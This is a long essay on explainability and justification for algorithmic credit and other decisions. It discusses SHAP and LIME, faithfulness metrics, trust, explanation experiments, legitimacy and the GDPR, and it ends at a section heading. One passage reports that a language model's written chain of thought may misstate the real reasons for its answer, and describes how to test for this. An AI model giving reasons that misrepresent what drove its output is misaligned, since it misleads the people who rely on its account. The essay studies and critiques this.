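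Two rules can give someone the same Shapley values and still require different changes from her. For example, one rule might accept exactly those people who differ from the applicant in one of the three features, and another exactly those who differ from her in two. No lender would use either rule, but both refuse her and give each of her features a share of −1/8. Any single change would get her the loan under the first rule, while she would have to change two features under the second.

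The shares also depend on the comparison group. Suppose only people with a steady income apply to this lender. The average chance of acceptance is then 3/4, her income gets a share of 0, and the default and the residence get −3/8 each, although the rule and the applicant are the same as before. An explanation that doesn't specify the comparison group is therefore incomplete, even if its figures are exact.

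Finally, we can't tell from the Shapley values whether a past default deserves a share of −7/24. That depends on how often borrowers with a default fail to repay, compared with similar borrowers without one, and SHAP uses no repayment figures in this calculation. The default would have the same Shapley value if the lender's records showed that it hardly mattered. Even repayment figures wouldn't settle whether it is fair to hold an old default against someone.

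### An explanation needs justification too

Under Durán's internalist definition, someone who has seen how an output arose also needs reasons to believe that account. A post hoc explanation provides at most the account, not the reasons to believe it. A second program produces this explanation, and that program may be as opaque as the first.

The IPO model also applies to the second program, LIME. Its input is the altered files with the classifier's answers, its procedure is to fit a weighted sum, and its output is a list of weights. A developer may know the input and the procedure but have no reason to believe that the weights describe the classifier well. She can easily check this for the lender's rule by working through the table above, but that rule fits on one line and needs no explanation. For a large network, which does need one, she has only an estimate from random samples.

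Post hoc explanations can still be useful despite this objection, because checking an explanation can be much easier than following the network. If LIME gives a feature a large weight, the developer can change that feature and see whether the output changes. She then relies on the explanation because it does well in tests, which is also why a reliabilist relies on a classifier. But someone has to run the tests, and the tests have to check the right thing.

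### What counts as a faithful explanation?

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's behaviour in the case at hand, and *plausible* if it seems reasonable to a human reader. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg and warns that a convincing explanation may not be accurate. "You were refused because of your past default" would sound plausible to most people even if the classifier had ignored defaults.

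There is no single test of faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three:

- *Infidelity* is the average squared difference between the changes in the output that the attributions predict and the changes that actually occur. Lower is better.
- *Sufficiency* is how much support for the output is lost if only the features named in the explanation remain. Lower is better.
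- *Comprehensiveness* is how much support is lost if those features are removed. Higher is better.

They prove that any two of these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. An example shows how this can happen with the last two. Suppose another lender refuses anyone who has both a past default and a short residence, and anyone who has both a low income and large debts. The lender refuses a man with all four problems. One explanation names his default and his short residence, and the other names his default and his low income. As before, a feature we remove is equally likely to be yes or no.

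If we keep only the default and the residence, refusal is still certain, so the first explanation has a perfect sufficiency score of 0. If we keep only the default and the income, the chance of acceptance is 1/4, so the second explanation scores 1/4, which is worse. The second explanation does better on comprehensiveness, where higher scores are better. Removing the default and the income raises the chance of acceptance to 1/4, so it scores 1/4. The first explanation scores 0, because the income and the debts still guarantee refusal when we remove the default and the residence.

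The first explanation shows that the lender's rule required a refusal. The second gives the man better advice, because fixing the two problems it names would get him the loan, while fixing the two in the first would not. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, and that anyone who chooses a test must justify the choice by the purpose and setting of the explanation. A lender that reports only "our explanations are 90% faithful" has not said which test it used or why that test was appropriate.

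### How well do LIME and SHAP do?

Krishna and colleagues provided early evidence that attribution methods disagree. They compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable, where 1 would mean that two methods rank the features identically. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which recounts this result, argues that much of the disagreement is unsurprising because the methods calculate different quantities. The two LIME settings and SHAP differ in this way for the lender's rule. The paper also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of intuitively desirable properties, so a better method won't remove every conflict.

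Pratama and Tseng's study is the closest to the applicant's situation. They trained a combination of five models on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications, then calculated SHAP values for 100 test cases and LIME values for 50. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.43 and not statistically significant. The overlap is also less impressive than it looks, because the models used 17 inputs and two random lists of ten would share about six.

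Pratama and Tseng add that the attribution for income was almost equally likely to be positive or negative for any given applicant, and they treat this as instability. But a high income should lower a person's estimated risk and a low one should raise it, so a faithful explanation would show some variation in sign.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, changed how a feature was represented, for example by replacing exact ages with age groups. The classifier's decision changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45–94% of cases, depending on the condition, the SHAP value for age changed considerably while the decision stayed the same. LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's when Patel repeated the same calculation. The overall ranking of the features hardly changed, so SHAP and LIME may be safer for describing which features matter in general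 than for telling one applicant how much her age counted.

Tests of faithfulness give mixed results. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored SHAP and LIME on a scale where random attributions get about 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. When the models predicted Californian house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. When they predicted wine quality from 11 correlated chemical measurements, SHAP scored only 0.29 and LIME 0.31. Borrowers' features are often correlated too, since people with higher incomes tend to take out larger loans.

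A harder test is to intervene inside a model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed each of 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with the SHAP values. Features with larger SHAP values tended to have larger effects, but the correlations were only 0.26 and 0.28 in the two set-ups. SHAP also didn't reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the result up or down.

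These results justify some confidence that the features at the top of a list matter. A lender would still need to check its own explanations on its own classifier before it could justifiably tell an applicant that her default accounted for 29% of the decision.

### Models that are readable from the start

Rudin, whom Pratama and Tseng cite, argues that these failures are a reason for high-stakes decisions to use only models that people can interpret directly. One argument for this view is that if a simple explanation matches the classifier in every case, the lender could use it instead of the classifier. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some cases, possibly including the applicant's.

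The dilemma is weaker against LIME, which only has to match the classifier near one case. A different simple model may fit each neighbourhood even if none fits them all. But the applicant then needs a reason to believe that the fit is good near her own case. She would not need this with a readable rule. If the lender publishes "steady income, and either no past default or a long residence", she can work out the sufficient reason and every possible remedy herself.

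How much accuracy a lender would lose by using a readable model depends on the data. Pratama and Tseng report that combinations of decision trees usually beat simpler models in credit scoring by a margin that is "material but not overwhelming". Their own model scored significantly higher than the best single model on a standard measure of how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. But out of 1,422 defaults, it missed only six fewer than a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. This comparison shows that extra complexity can bring little benefit, but because a random forest isn't readable either, it doesn't show that a readable model would have done as well.

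Readable models have other limits. A decision tree with ten thousand branches is readable only in principle. In image recognition, the inputs are pixels, and a short rule about pixels would probably be useless. A lender can also keep a readable rule secret, as the applicant's lender does. Readability provides justification for the procedure but not for the output. It does make mistakes in the rule easier to find, as with the model that rated asthma patients as low-risk, but somebody with the right knowledge still has to look for them.

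### When is trust warranted?

An explanation that doesn't fully justify a decision might still be valuable if it led people to trust good systems and distrust bad ones. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines both trust and trustworthiness relative to a particular task, or "contract". A person trusts a model with a contract if she believes that the model can fulfil it and accepts the risk that it won't. The model is trustworthy if it can in fact fulfil the contract.

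A user's trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. One test is whether her trust would fall if the model were made worse. In Jacovi and colleagues' example, a user trusts a program because it has a polished screen design. The design could even be a fairly good sign of quality, since well-funded developers may produce both better designs and better models. But if somebody damaged the model and left the screen as it was, the user would trust it as much as before. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and never disappoints her.

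Warranted trust has two sources. *Intrinsic* trust comes from understanding how the model actually reasons and finding that this matches one's prior idea of good reasoning. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behaviour, just as we might trust a doctor for a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence for extrinsic trust may be test results, performance in use, or the opinion of an expert who has examined the model. This trust is only as good as the evaluation, so testing a lending model on the wrong group of borrowers can't support it.

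Both conditions for intrinsic trust are hard to meet. An unfaithful explanation fails the first, because the user hasn't understood how the model actually reaches its decisions. The second can fail even with a simple decision tree, because a layperson who doesn't know which symptoms indicate a rare disease can follow every branch and still be unable to tell whether the tree is any good.

An explanation can also support trust in a model with a poor record. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time overall, but more often for some groups than for others. If an explanation reveals this pattern, a loan officer can rely on the model for the groups where it is more accurate and ignore it for the rest. The explanation should therefore help the officer anticipate when the model is right, and should produce warranted distrust if the model is bad.

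Research often measures how much people trust a system, which is less useful than measuring whether their trust is warranted. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. The relationship is weak, with explainability accounting for about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the correlation doesn't distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust, so it would also rise if explanations made people trust bad systems more.

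### Do explanations help people reject wrong outputs?

Experiments can test this more directly by giving people AI advice, some of it wrong, with or without an explanation. If explanations support warranted trust, people who see them should follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. Compared with AI advice alone, adding an explanation increased people's accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the studies with a low risk of bias, the increase was only 0.05 and not statistically significant. No type of explanation was significantly better than another. People did much better with explained advice than with no help (0.52 standard deviations), so most of the benefit seems to come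 from the advice.

Haag measured overall accuracy, which could hide two opposite effects. If explanations make people follow all advice more readily, they improve decisions when the advice is right and worsen them when it is wrong.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, asked 257 medical students in China to choose medications in 15 scenarios each, with advice from GPT-4o, a language model that was right 73% of the time. An explanation raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. Presenting the advice as probabilities, such as "70% B, 30% A", increased the harm. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a better one would give wrong advice less often, but that wouldn't help students recognise the wrong advice that remained.

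Given these two effects, explanations therefore do more good than harm only if the advice is right more than about 44% of the time. Khanna and colleagues' model was well above that threshold, and the average gain was 3.3 points. But a classifier's accuracy can be above the threshold overall and below it for one group. In the lender's test results, only 40% of the refusals of people under 25 were correct. If loan officers reacted as the medical students did, which is untested, explaining those refusals would make the officers slightly less accurate.

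Other experiments find a smaller effect or none when the advice is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance (following correct advice or overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain therefore doesn't show that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

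*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 innovations. Evaluators who received written reasons for the AI's recommendations followed them more often than those who received only the recommendations, but their decisions were no better.

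People may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content, which would explain these results. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) supports this by citing an earlier experiment in which people dealt best with wrong predictions in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Trust based only on the presence of an explanation is unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' definition, because it would be just as strong if the model were worse.

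There may be better ways to use explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes between helping users understand a system and getting them to consider the evidence for themselves. A lender could follow the second approach by having the officer read the file and write down a decision before seeing the classifier's. Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI is very confident or the user is inexperienced. That might suit an adviser, but it would not help a refused applicant, who has most reason to want the grounds for a decision when those grounds are weak. These experiments measure how explanations affect the decision-maker, and a notice to the applicant has a different purpose.

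### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can produce a fluent explanation of any decision, including its own. Many models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of steps that leads to the answer. Atf and Lewis recount an early finding by Turpin that these steps may misrepresent the actual reasons for a prediction. That finding concerned older models, so it is a reason to test newer ones but doesn't prove that they have the same fault.

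A tester can check a chain of thought in the same way as a LIME explanation. If the chain of thought gives a default as the reason for refusing a loan, the tester can remove the default and see whether the answer changes, then restore it and alter something not listed among the reasons, such as the applicant's name. If changing the name changes the answer, the stated reasons were incomplete at best.

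Pratama and Tseng audited a related use, in which a language model turns attributions into prose for a loan officer. They gave the model the four most important features of one case, each with a sign showing whether it raised or lowered the risk. The model's text described three of the features as raising the risk when their signs showed the opposite. This is a single case with a model of 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. But the instructions already followed the usual precautions, and only a check of the finished text revealed the mistake. The audit also didn't concern the model's own reasoning, because a different program had made the credit decision.

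Based on an experiment with students, Khanna and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's explanations were equally persuasive whether its advice was right or wrong. The explanations changed the students' beliefs more when the advice was wrong, so the students can't have been using them to detect errors.

A stated reason can be useful even if it had no influence on the model's answer. Suppose a model recommends a drug and cites a medical guideline. If the doctor looks up the guideline and finds that it does recommend the drug for this patient, she has good grounds for accepting the output, however the model arrived at it. The cited reason then serves as an argument she has checked herself, but it doesn't justify any belief about the model's procedure. If she doesn't check it, it gives her little more justification than the model's track record does.

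A refused loan applicant needs to know which reasons influenced the lender's decision, not just hear a good argument for it. If the stated reasons had no influence, she could refute all of them and still be refused.

### What each kind of explanation can justify

In terms of the three components, each kind of explanation helps in a different place.

| Explanation | Input: which values went in? | Procedure: how do they lead to a label? | Output: is the label correct? |
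|---|---|---|---|
| LIME or SHAP | Yes, if it also lists the values | In part, if it is faithful: which features mattered in this case | No |
| Sufficient reason or counterfactual explanation | Yes, for the values it mentions | In part: what guaranteed this decision, or would have changed it | No |
| Readable rule | No | Yes | No, without evidence that the rule predicts well |
| Reasons written by a language model | Only after comparison with the file | Only after a test of faithfulness | Yes, if the reader can check the argument |

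The "no" entries in the last column need a qualification, because explanations can undermine an output more easily than they can support it. No list of features is enough to support a refusal, because the officer also needs to know how borrowers with the same values repaid. But he may need only one item on the list to reject it. If the list includes "past default" and the applicant can prove that the default was by someone else with the same name, the refusal is no longer justified. This works only if the explanation is faithful enough to include the mistake and somebody reads it looking for mistakes.

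## What justification is owed to the people decided about?

A lender may have good evidence that its classifier is usually right, and may be able to list the features that mattered most in one case. A refused applicant can accept all of this and still ask why she should put up with the decision. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, traces the worry about opacity to this kind of question. People expect one another to explain and justify their decisions, so it bothers them when a computer rejects a credit card application without further explanation. Someone who asks why at that point wants reasons that justify the decision, not just a list of its causes.

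According to Müller, people ask only for "justification to an extent", not complete transparency, and they ask for more justification when more is at stake. Müller adds that they expect it from the humans who use the system. Expecting the system to give its own reasons would credit it with far more moral autonomy than anyone thinks it has.

This account fits decisions about people better than it fits opacity in general. Astronomers worry about simulations they can't check, even though those simulations involve no person who is owed a justification. Müller also treats Durán and Formanek's definition of opacity as part of the same debate, but a lender could meet that definition's requirement to set out every step of the computation and still give the applicant no moral justification.

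### Three levels of opacity

What a lender can offer depends on who doesn't know the reasons for its decision. Müller distinguishes three levels of opacity. *Shallow opacity* affects only the people decided about, because the institution could find out the reasons if it wanted to. *Standard opacity* also affects experts, as with a large neural network. *Deep opacity* is opacity that no expert could remove, even with the best possible algorithm.

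Müller's examples of deep opacity come from privacy. Nobody can fully know what someone could learn from a set of data, because a new method or a second dataset may reveal something that nobody can find today. If an applicant agrees to let a lender store her past addresses, neither she nor the lender knows what someone could later infer from them. Müller concludes that she can't give informed consent.

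The applicant in the running example faces shallow opacity, which is close to what Burrell calls secrecy. Under standard opacity, the lender can't fully explain the individual refusal, but it chose to use the network and can be expected to defend that choice. Under deep opacity, the lender can't meaningfully promise what the data will never reveal, but it can still collect less data, or add random noise to it, which Müller recommends where only general patterns matter.

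### Does opacity make authority illegitimate?

Governments use classifiers too, and they can take away a person's money or freedom. They therefore need *legitimacy*, a right to impose their decisions. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher discussed whether "algocracy", or government by algorithm, undermines it. Chomanski (2022) reconstructs the argument as follows, adding that Danaher doesn't seem to endorse all of it:

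1. Algocracy involves algorithms.
2. Algorithms are opaque.
3. Opacity prevents people from understanding decisions and taking an informed part in them.
4. Without understanding and informed participation, a government's decisions have no legitimacy.
5. Opacity therefore undermines legitimacy (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. Algocracy therefore undermines legitimacy (from 1 and 5).

The second premise is too general. If a city council awarded hardship loans by the rule in the running example and printed that rule on the application form, the procedure would be transparent to anyone who read the form. At most, the argument applies to systems that are opaque to the people they affect.

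Whether the third premise is true by definition, as Chomanski thinks, depends on what people need to understand. Officials can often answer for a system's rules without tracing each computation. A finance minister can defend a tax rate, and voters can reject it, without checking anyone's tax bill. Similarly, the council could defend its choice of features, the risk of default it accepts and its appeals process even if no official ever adds up the weights.

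This reply works well for a rule that somebody chose. But with a trained network, the officials choose the goal, the data and the threshold, while the training program sets the weights. If the network has learned to penalise people who moved recently, the council may not know there is anything to justify.

It also isn't enough that people could understand a system if they tried hard. Chomanski imagines a city that must consult its residents before changing a law, and invites them all to a meeting they can reach only by helicopter, which hardly any of them can afford. Learning to read algorithms is also expensive, and poor people, who are often the targets of such systems, can least afford it. Many others have no incentive to learn, since one vote rarely changes anything. When some cities invited residents to help with planning through digital mapping systems, most seem to have decided it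 wasn't worth the effort.

A counterfactual explanation ("we would have accepted you with twice the income") looks like an easier solution. Chomanski objects that people need technical skill to judge whether the explanation is accurate. This requirement seems too demanding, since people could rely on independent auditors they have reason to trust, as they do in Chomanski's own examples.

Chomanski would weaken the fourth premise. On his version, a lack of understanding is a reason to think a decision is less legitimate, but other considerations can outweigh it. Legitimacy then comes in degrees, and a government that wants to use an opaque system has to show that the benefits are worth the loss of legitimacy.

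The benefit Chomanski has in mind is accuracy. In Chomanski's example, a queen called Oona judges criminal cases, but hunger and the results of polo matches affect her verdicts. She takes on a sage who gives opinions but never explains them, and trustworthy auditors find that her verdicts become more accurate. The auditors then find that the sage is more accurate alone, so Oona defers to the sage whenever they disagree. Chomanski thinks we should welcome each change, because we would accept an Oona who had become equally accurate through experience, even if she couldn't explain some of her verdicts. Real judges are hardly more transparent. In one study that Chomanski cites, judges setting bail said they had considered many factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions simply followed the prosecutors' recommendations.

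The bail study is a good reason not to compare algorithms with an ideal judge. The story of the sage is less convincing as a model for lending, because the story's auditors know who was guilty, while a lender's auditors can't find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The sage also gives the defendant no reasons to challenge. A judge who gives a reason, even an insincere one, commits herself to it in public, and a higher court can overturn her verdict if the reason is bad.

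### What moved the decision and what makes it right

If an insincere reason can be useful, perhaps people don't need to know what caused a decision. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend this view with a distinction from the philosophy of action. A *motivating reason* is what moved someone to act, while a *normative reason* is what counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moved anyone. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects he has a disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. His motivating reason fully explains the donation, but the normative reasons are on balance against it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

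Babic and colleagues note that an American appeal court normally examines the reasons in the trial judge's opinion, not what went on in the judge's mind. They want algorithmic decisions to be judged in the same way, by the reasons that can be given for them. Methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to provide the equivalent of motivating reasons, the ones that actually led to the decision, but in their view usually fail to. Suppose a program ranks 100 patients for a kidney and puts 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 younger black patients in good health. Tom, who is black, is in 57th place. Even an exact account of how the program calculated his place wouldn't make the ranking any fairer. Babic and colleagues conclude that what matters to Tom is a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation.

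Muralidharan and Savulescu go further and argue that a justifiable algorithm doesn't need to be transparent at all. They imagine a "Justifiable AI" made of two models. The first is a black box that recommends a decision, and the second, trained on the relevant subject matter and on moral philosophy, writes an argument for why the recommendation is correct. A human then accepts or rejects it. (Babic and colleagues, who share an author with this paper, are sceptical of automating justifications, because they think that moral reasoning should stay with people.)

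The example is a cancer patient called Dave. His doctor favours chemotherapy, which may give him a few more years, but the system recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity. An explanation would tell Dave that his ethnicity counted, which sounds outrageous and doesn't help him choose. A justification would tell him that chemotherapy would probably spoil his enjoyment of food, which matters more to him than a longer life. The system used his ethnicity only as a proxy for facts like this one.

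Muralidharan and Savulescu then take four purposes that people expect transparency to serve, and argue that justifiability serves each at least as well.

Muralidharan and Savulescu illustrate procedural unfairness with Sam, a black man with a credit score of 680. A bank's system refuses him, and its stated reason is that his score is below 720. It refuses similar white applicants only if their scores are below 660. Either limit would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that looking inside the system wouldn't reliably reveal the injustice, because past discrimination has made race a predictor of repayment, so even a procedurally fair system will tend to use race or something correlated with it. They say auditors should instead compare the justifications the bank gives in similar cases.

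The second purpose of justification is to help people plan. If Sam learned that the system counts his race against him, he couldn't do anything about it. But if the banker accepts only recommendations with a good justification, Sam just has to meet reasonable standards, such as having a decent credit score.

They argue that people should contest decisions that fail to meet the proper standards, and that how a system reached a decision doesn't affect whether it meets them. Dave has no grounds to contest a recommendation that really is best for him.

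On trust, they argue that seeing how a system works doesn't make it more reliable, but a written justification can make the final decision more reliable. Any argument for a wrong decision must contain a false claim or a bad inference, which an expert may spot. A doctor who has assessed the argument can also take responsibility for the decision.

### When the good reason isn't the real one

The argument about trust depends on people noticing bad arguments, but the medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment failed to notice them. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that a sound justification supports a decision even if people can't always tell it from a bogus one. That is true, but an applicant who can't tell the two apart gains little from being given a sound one.

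Sam's case raises a harder problem, because nothing in his justification is false. A score of 680 fails a limit of 720 and passes a limit of 660, and both limits are reasonable. The second model could therefore write equally sound arguments for refusing him and for accepting him. In this story, his race determined the decision. Whenever the normative reasons allow more than one decision, a wrongful ground can determine which one is made without appearing in the justification.

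Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal court, however good the judge's opinion was. They call this an extreme exception. It may be less extreme for algorithms, given Muralidharan and Savulescu's own claim that systems will almost inevitably use race as a factor. (They deny that this is always procedurally unfair, but someone has to find out when it is.)

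Muralidharan and Savulescu's remedy for Sam is a good one, because comparing justifications across cases would expose the two limits. But an auditor who discovers that the limit depends on race has learned how the applicants' features lead to decisions. In the terms of the IPO model, she has gained justification for part of the procedure. Muralidharan and Savulescu can call transparency unnecessary here only because they use the word to mean knowledge of a system's inner workings.

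A justification that had no influence on the decision is also a poor guide to what would change the next one. Suppose a lender's network refuses everyone from the applicant's street, but a second model generates a justification that cites her past default and short residence. Both facts are true, and together they are enough for a refusal under the lender's published standards. She stays at her address until her residence counts as long and applies again, but the network refuses her again. Muralidharan and Savulescu would expect the loan officer to see that the refusal no longer has a good justification and overrule the network. Her protection then depends entirely on the officer. If the lender lets the network decide alone, or the officer accepts whatever the second model generates next, she has wasted years trying to meet a standard the network never used.

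The lender should therefore give her a reason that is both good and binding. A reason is binding if the lender applies it to everyone in her position and would have decided differently had it not held. An auditor can test this without understanding the network, by changing the residence in the file and running the program again.

### Being treated as someone who knows

A person may suffer a further harm when she can't contest a verdict, even if the verdict is correct. *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies* (Symons and Alvarado, 2022) applies the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of *epistemic injustice*, which someone suffers when others wrongly give her less credit as a knower because of her social position. In the *testimonial* form, others don't believe her when they should. In the *hermeneutical* form, unjust social conditions deprive her of the concepts she needs to understand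 her experience. Fricker's example is sexual harassment, which was harder to resist before it had a name.

Symons and Alvarado's main case is that of Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York with a model record of rehabilitation. The parole board denied him parole, citing his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Rodriguez compared his answers and score with those of other prisoners and worked out that one answer on the questionnaire had probably raised his score a great deal. He couldn't prove it, because the company treats how it weights the answers as a trade secret. His supervisor agreed with him and wrote to request a new assessment, but the letter had no effect.

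The lawyer and the board members couldn't examine the program either. Symons and Alvarado say it diminished them as knowers too, but not unjustly, because they took part voluntarily and the decision wasn't about them.

Their label for Rodriguez's own situation, hermeneutical injustice, is debatable. He seems to have understood that he had been scored unfairly on a questionnaire, but he lacked access to the weights. Testimonial injustice fits the case better, because two people with first-hand knowledge offered evidence of a mistake and the prison system trusted the score over them without checking.

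Trusting a program over a person isn't always unjust. In another of Symons and Alvarado's examples, a university dean won't try to keep an art historian because software has calculated that her departure won't affect the university's reputation. The head of her department disagrees. Symons and Alvarado accept that the dean could defer to the software without wronging anybody if it really were more reliable than the department head. But such software often leaves out exhibition catalogues, which matter in art history, so the dean is wrong to rank it above an expert.

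The same test applies to a loan applicant who was refused and says the default in her file belongs to someone else. Credit files may be right more often than the people who dispute them, so the loan officer may reasonably doubt her at first. But he wrongs her if he refuses to look at her evidence because the file comes from a computer and she is only an applicant.

### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

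Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to an explanation of decisions made about them. The right protects an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, a person's ability to follow the rules that apply to her and to represent her interests to those who decide about her. This interest is especially important in hierarchical institutions that people can't simply leave. Opacity seriously threatens it, and Vredenburgh argues that only an explanation of the rules can protect it, covering both how they led to the decision and what justifies them. She thinks the burden of providing such explanations is tolerable. An interview published by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, illustrates the worry with ordinary cases in which a bank or landlord turns people down without giving a reason, leaving them no basis to object.

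Borrowing is a less clear case than prison or taxation, because an applicant can go to another lender. That option helps little if the other lenders use the same classifier.

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, instead defend explanation on grounds of trust and informed consent. They argue that consent can't be a single, finished transaction when a company may later use the data for something else. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, Seth Lazar holds that the public as a whole must be able to know and challenge how those in power govern it, and that opaque systems may make this impossible.

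In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg reject such a right. They argue that, with a few exceptions, an explanation is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or worse than some alternative. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in other areas of policy. They admit that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

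In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) have the more practical worry that a right to an explanation could become another "illusion of remedy", since privacy law has long burdened individuals with rights that the average person can't use well. They would keep such rights but pay more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act for users.

The strength of these objections depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 people a year, 100 of them because of somebody else's default. An auditor who rechecks 500 refusals at random will probably find none of these mistakes, since the expected number is 0.5. Each of the 100 applicants could spot the mistake immediately if the lender showed her the data it held on her. But if the lender refuses people from one street twice as often as similar people elsewhere, an auditor can detect that,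 while no applicant can see it from her own refusal letter. Karlan and Kugelberg's exceptions are rare as a share of all decisions, but the people affected can't know that they are exceptions until they see the explanation. This supports a right to see one's own data and the reason for the refusal, but not a right to an account of the whole network, which would be of little use to most people.

### Three gaps and three ways to object

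*The explanation dialogues* (2025) treats explanation as a prerequisite for contesting an automated decision, and adopts Kaminski and Urban's view that contesting serves to correct errors, prevent unjust outcomes and make decisions more consistent. Each of these purposes depends on a different component of the IPO model, and a gap in that component blocks it.

| What the applicant has no justification for | What she can't do | What she needs from the lender |
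|---|---|---|
| Input | Correct wrong data | The values it entered for her |
| Procedure | Challenge the rule | The features it uses and how they count |
| Output | Dispute the verdict | Repayment figures for similar borrowers, and the risk it accepts |

Under the lender's formula, the applicant scores 1 and needs 2. If the default on her record belongs to someone else with the same name, correcting the error raises her score to 2 and gets her the loan. She can't ask for the correction if she doesn't know the default is there. She wouldn't find out from a published rule, since she would assume the lender had her details right.

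Suppose instead that the default is hers, and that she has a short residence because she moved to look after her mother. She needs to know how residence counts, not just that it does, to ask for a change that would help her. If the lender dropped residence and kept the same threshold, her score would still be 1 and she still wouldn't get the loan. If it treated carers as long residents, her score would be 2.

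A loan applicant under 25 who is refused can dispute the decision while accepting both the data and the rule. If she knew that 60% of the borrowers under 25 whom the classifier labelled "refuse" in the lender's test had repaid, she could say that people like her are more likely to repay than not. The lender could answer that it loses money on average when the risk of default is above 10%. They would then at least be arguing about the right question, which is whether a lender may turn away three people who would repay in order to avoid two who wouldn't.

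The moral case for these objections doesn't depend on the law, but the law already supports some of them. For example, lenders in the United States must give specific reasons for refusing credit, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### Who has to hold the justification?

The lender makes the decision, so it needs justification for all three components. In the running example, the loan officer knows what he entered and the developer knows the rule, but neither can defend the refusal alone. Even if every part of the justification exists somewhere in the company, somebody must be able to put the parts together when the applicant asks, and must have the authority to change the decision if the parts don't fit together.

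An auditor can have some of the justification on the applicant's behalf. If the applicant has good reason to trust an auditor who reports that the rule predicts repayment well, she has grounds to believe the report, just as a patient can believe a doctor about a drug's effects. The auditor can also examine thousands of cases, which the applicant can't, without publishing a rule that dishonest applicants might exploit. The applicant then no longer depends on the lender's word, even if the classifier's procedure remains opaque to her.

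This arrangement has two limits. The auditor can't supply what only the applicant knows, such as whether a default is hers or why she moved, so the lender still has to show her its entries about her and the reason for the refusal. Holding a justification on someone's behalf is also useless without the power to act on it. Rodriguez's supervisor understood the problem and took his side, but the score did not change.

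Moral justification is harder to delegate than epistemic justification because the lender owes it *to* the applicant. Muralidharan and Savulescu give the example of a parole hearing where a highly reliable psychiatrist predicts that a prisoner will reoffend. The prisoner may have good grounds to believe the prediction, but he still wants to hear what makes him dangerous, and Smart and colleagues would agree that he is owed that explanation. If an applicant finds the lender's reasons difficult, an advocate can receive them and contest them for her. But she must be able to understand and answer those reasons if the advocate explains them, or the lender has justified its decision only to other experts.

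## What must decision-makers be able to explain by law?

In the European Union, a refused applicant's strongest rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects for a person or affect her to a similar degree. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if European or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on her consent must still let her have a person intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

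Article 15 of the GDPR lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them. If a decision falls under Article 22, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for them. Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, but recitals only guide the interpretation of a law and create no rights. A court therefore had to settle whether the GDPR gives anyone a right to an explanation.

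### When a score is already a decision

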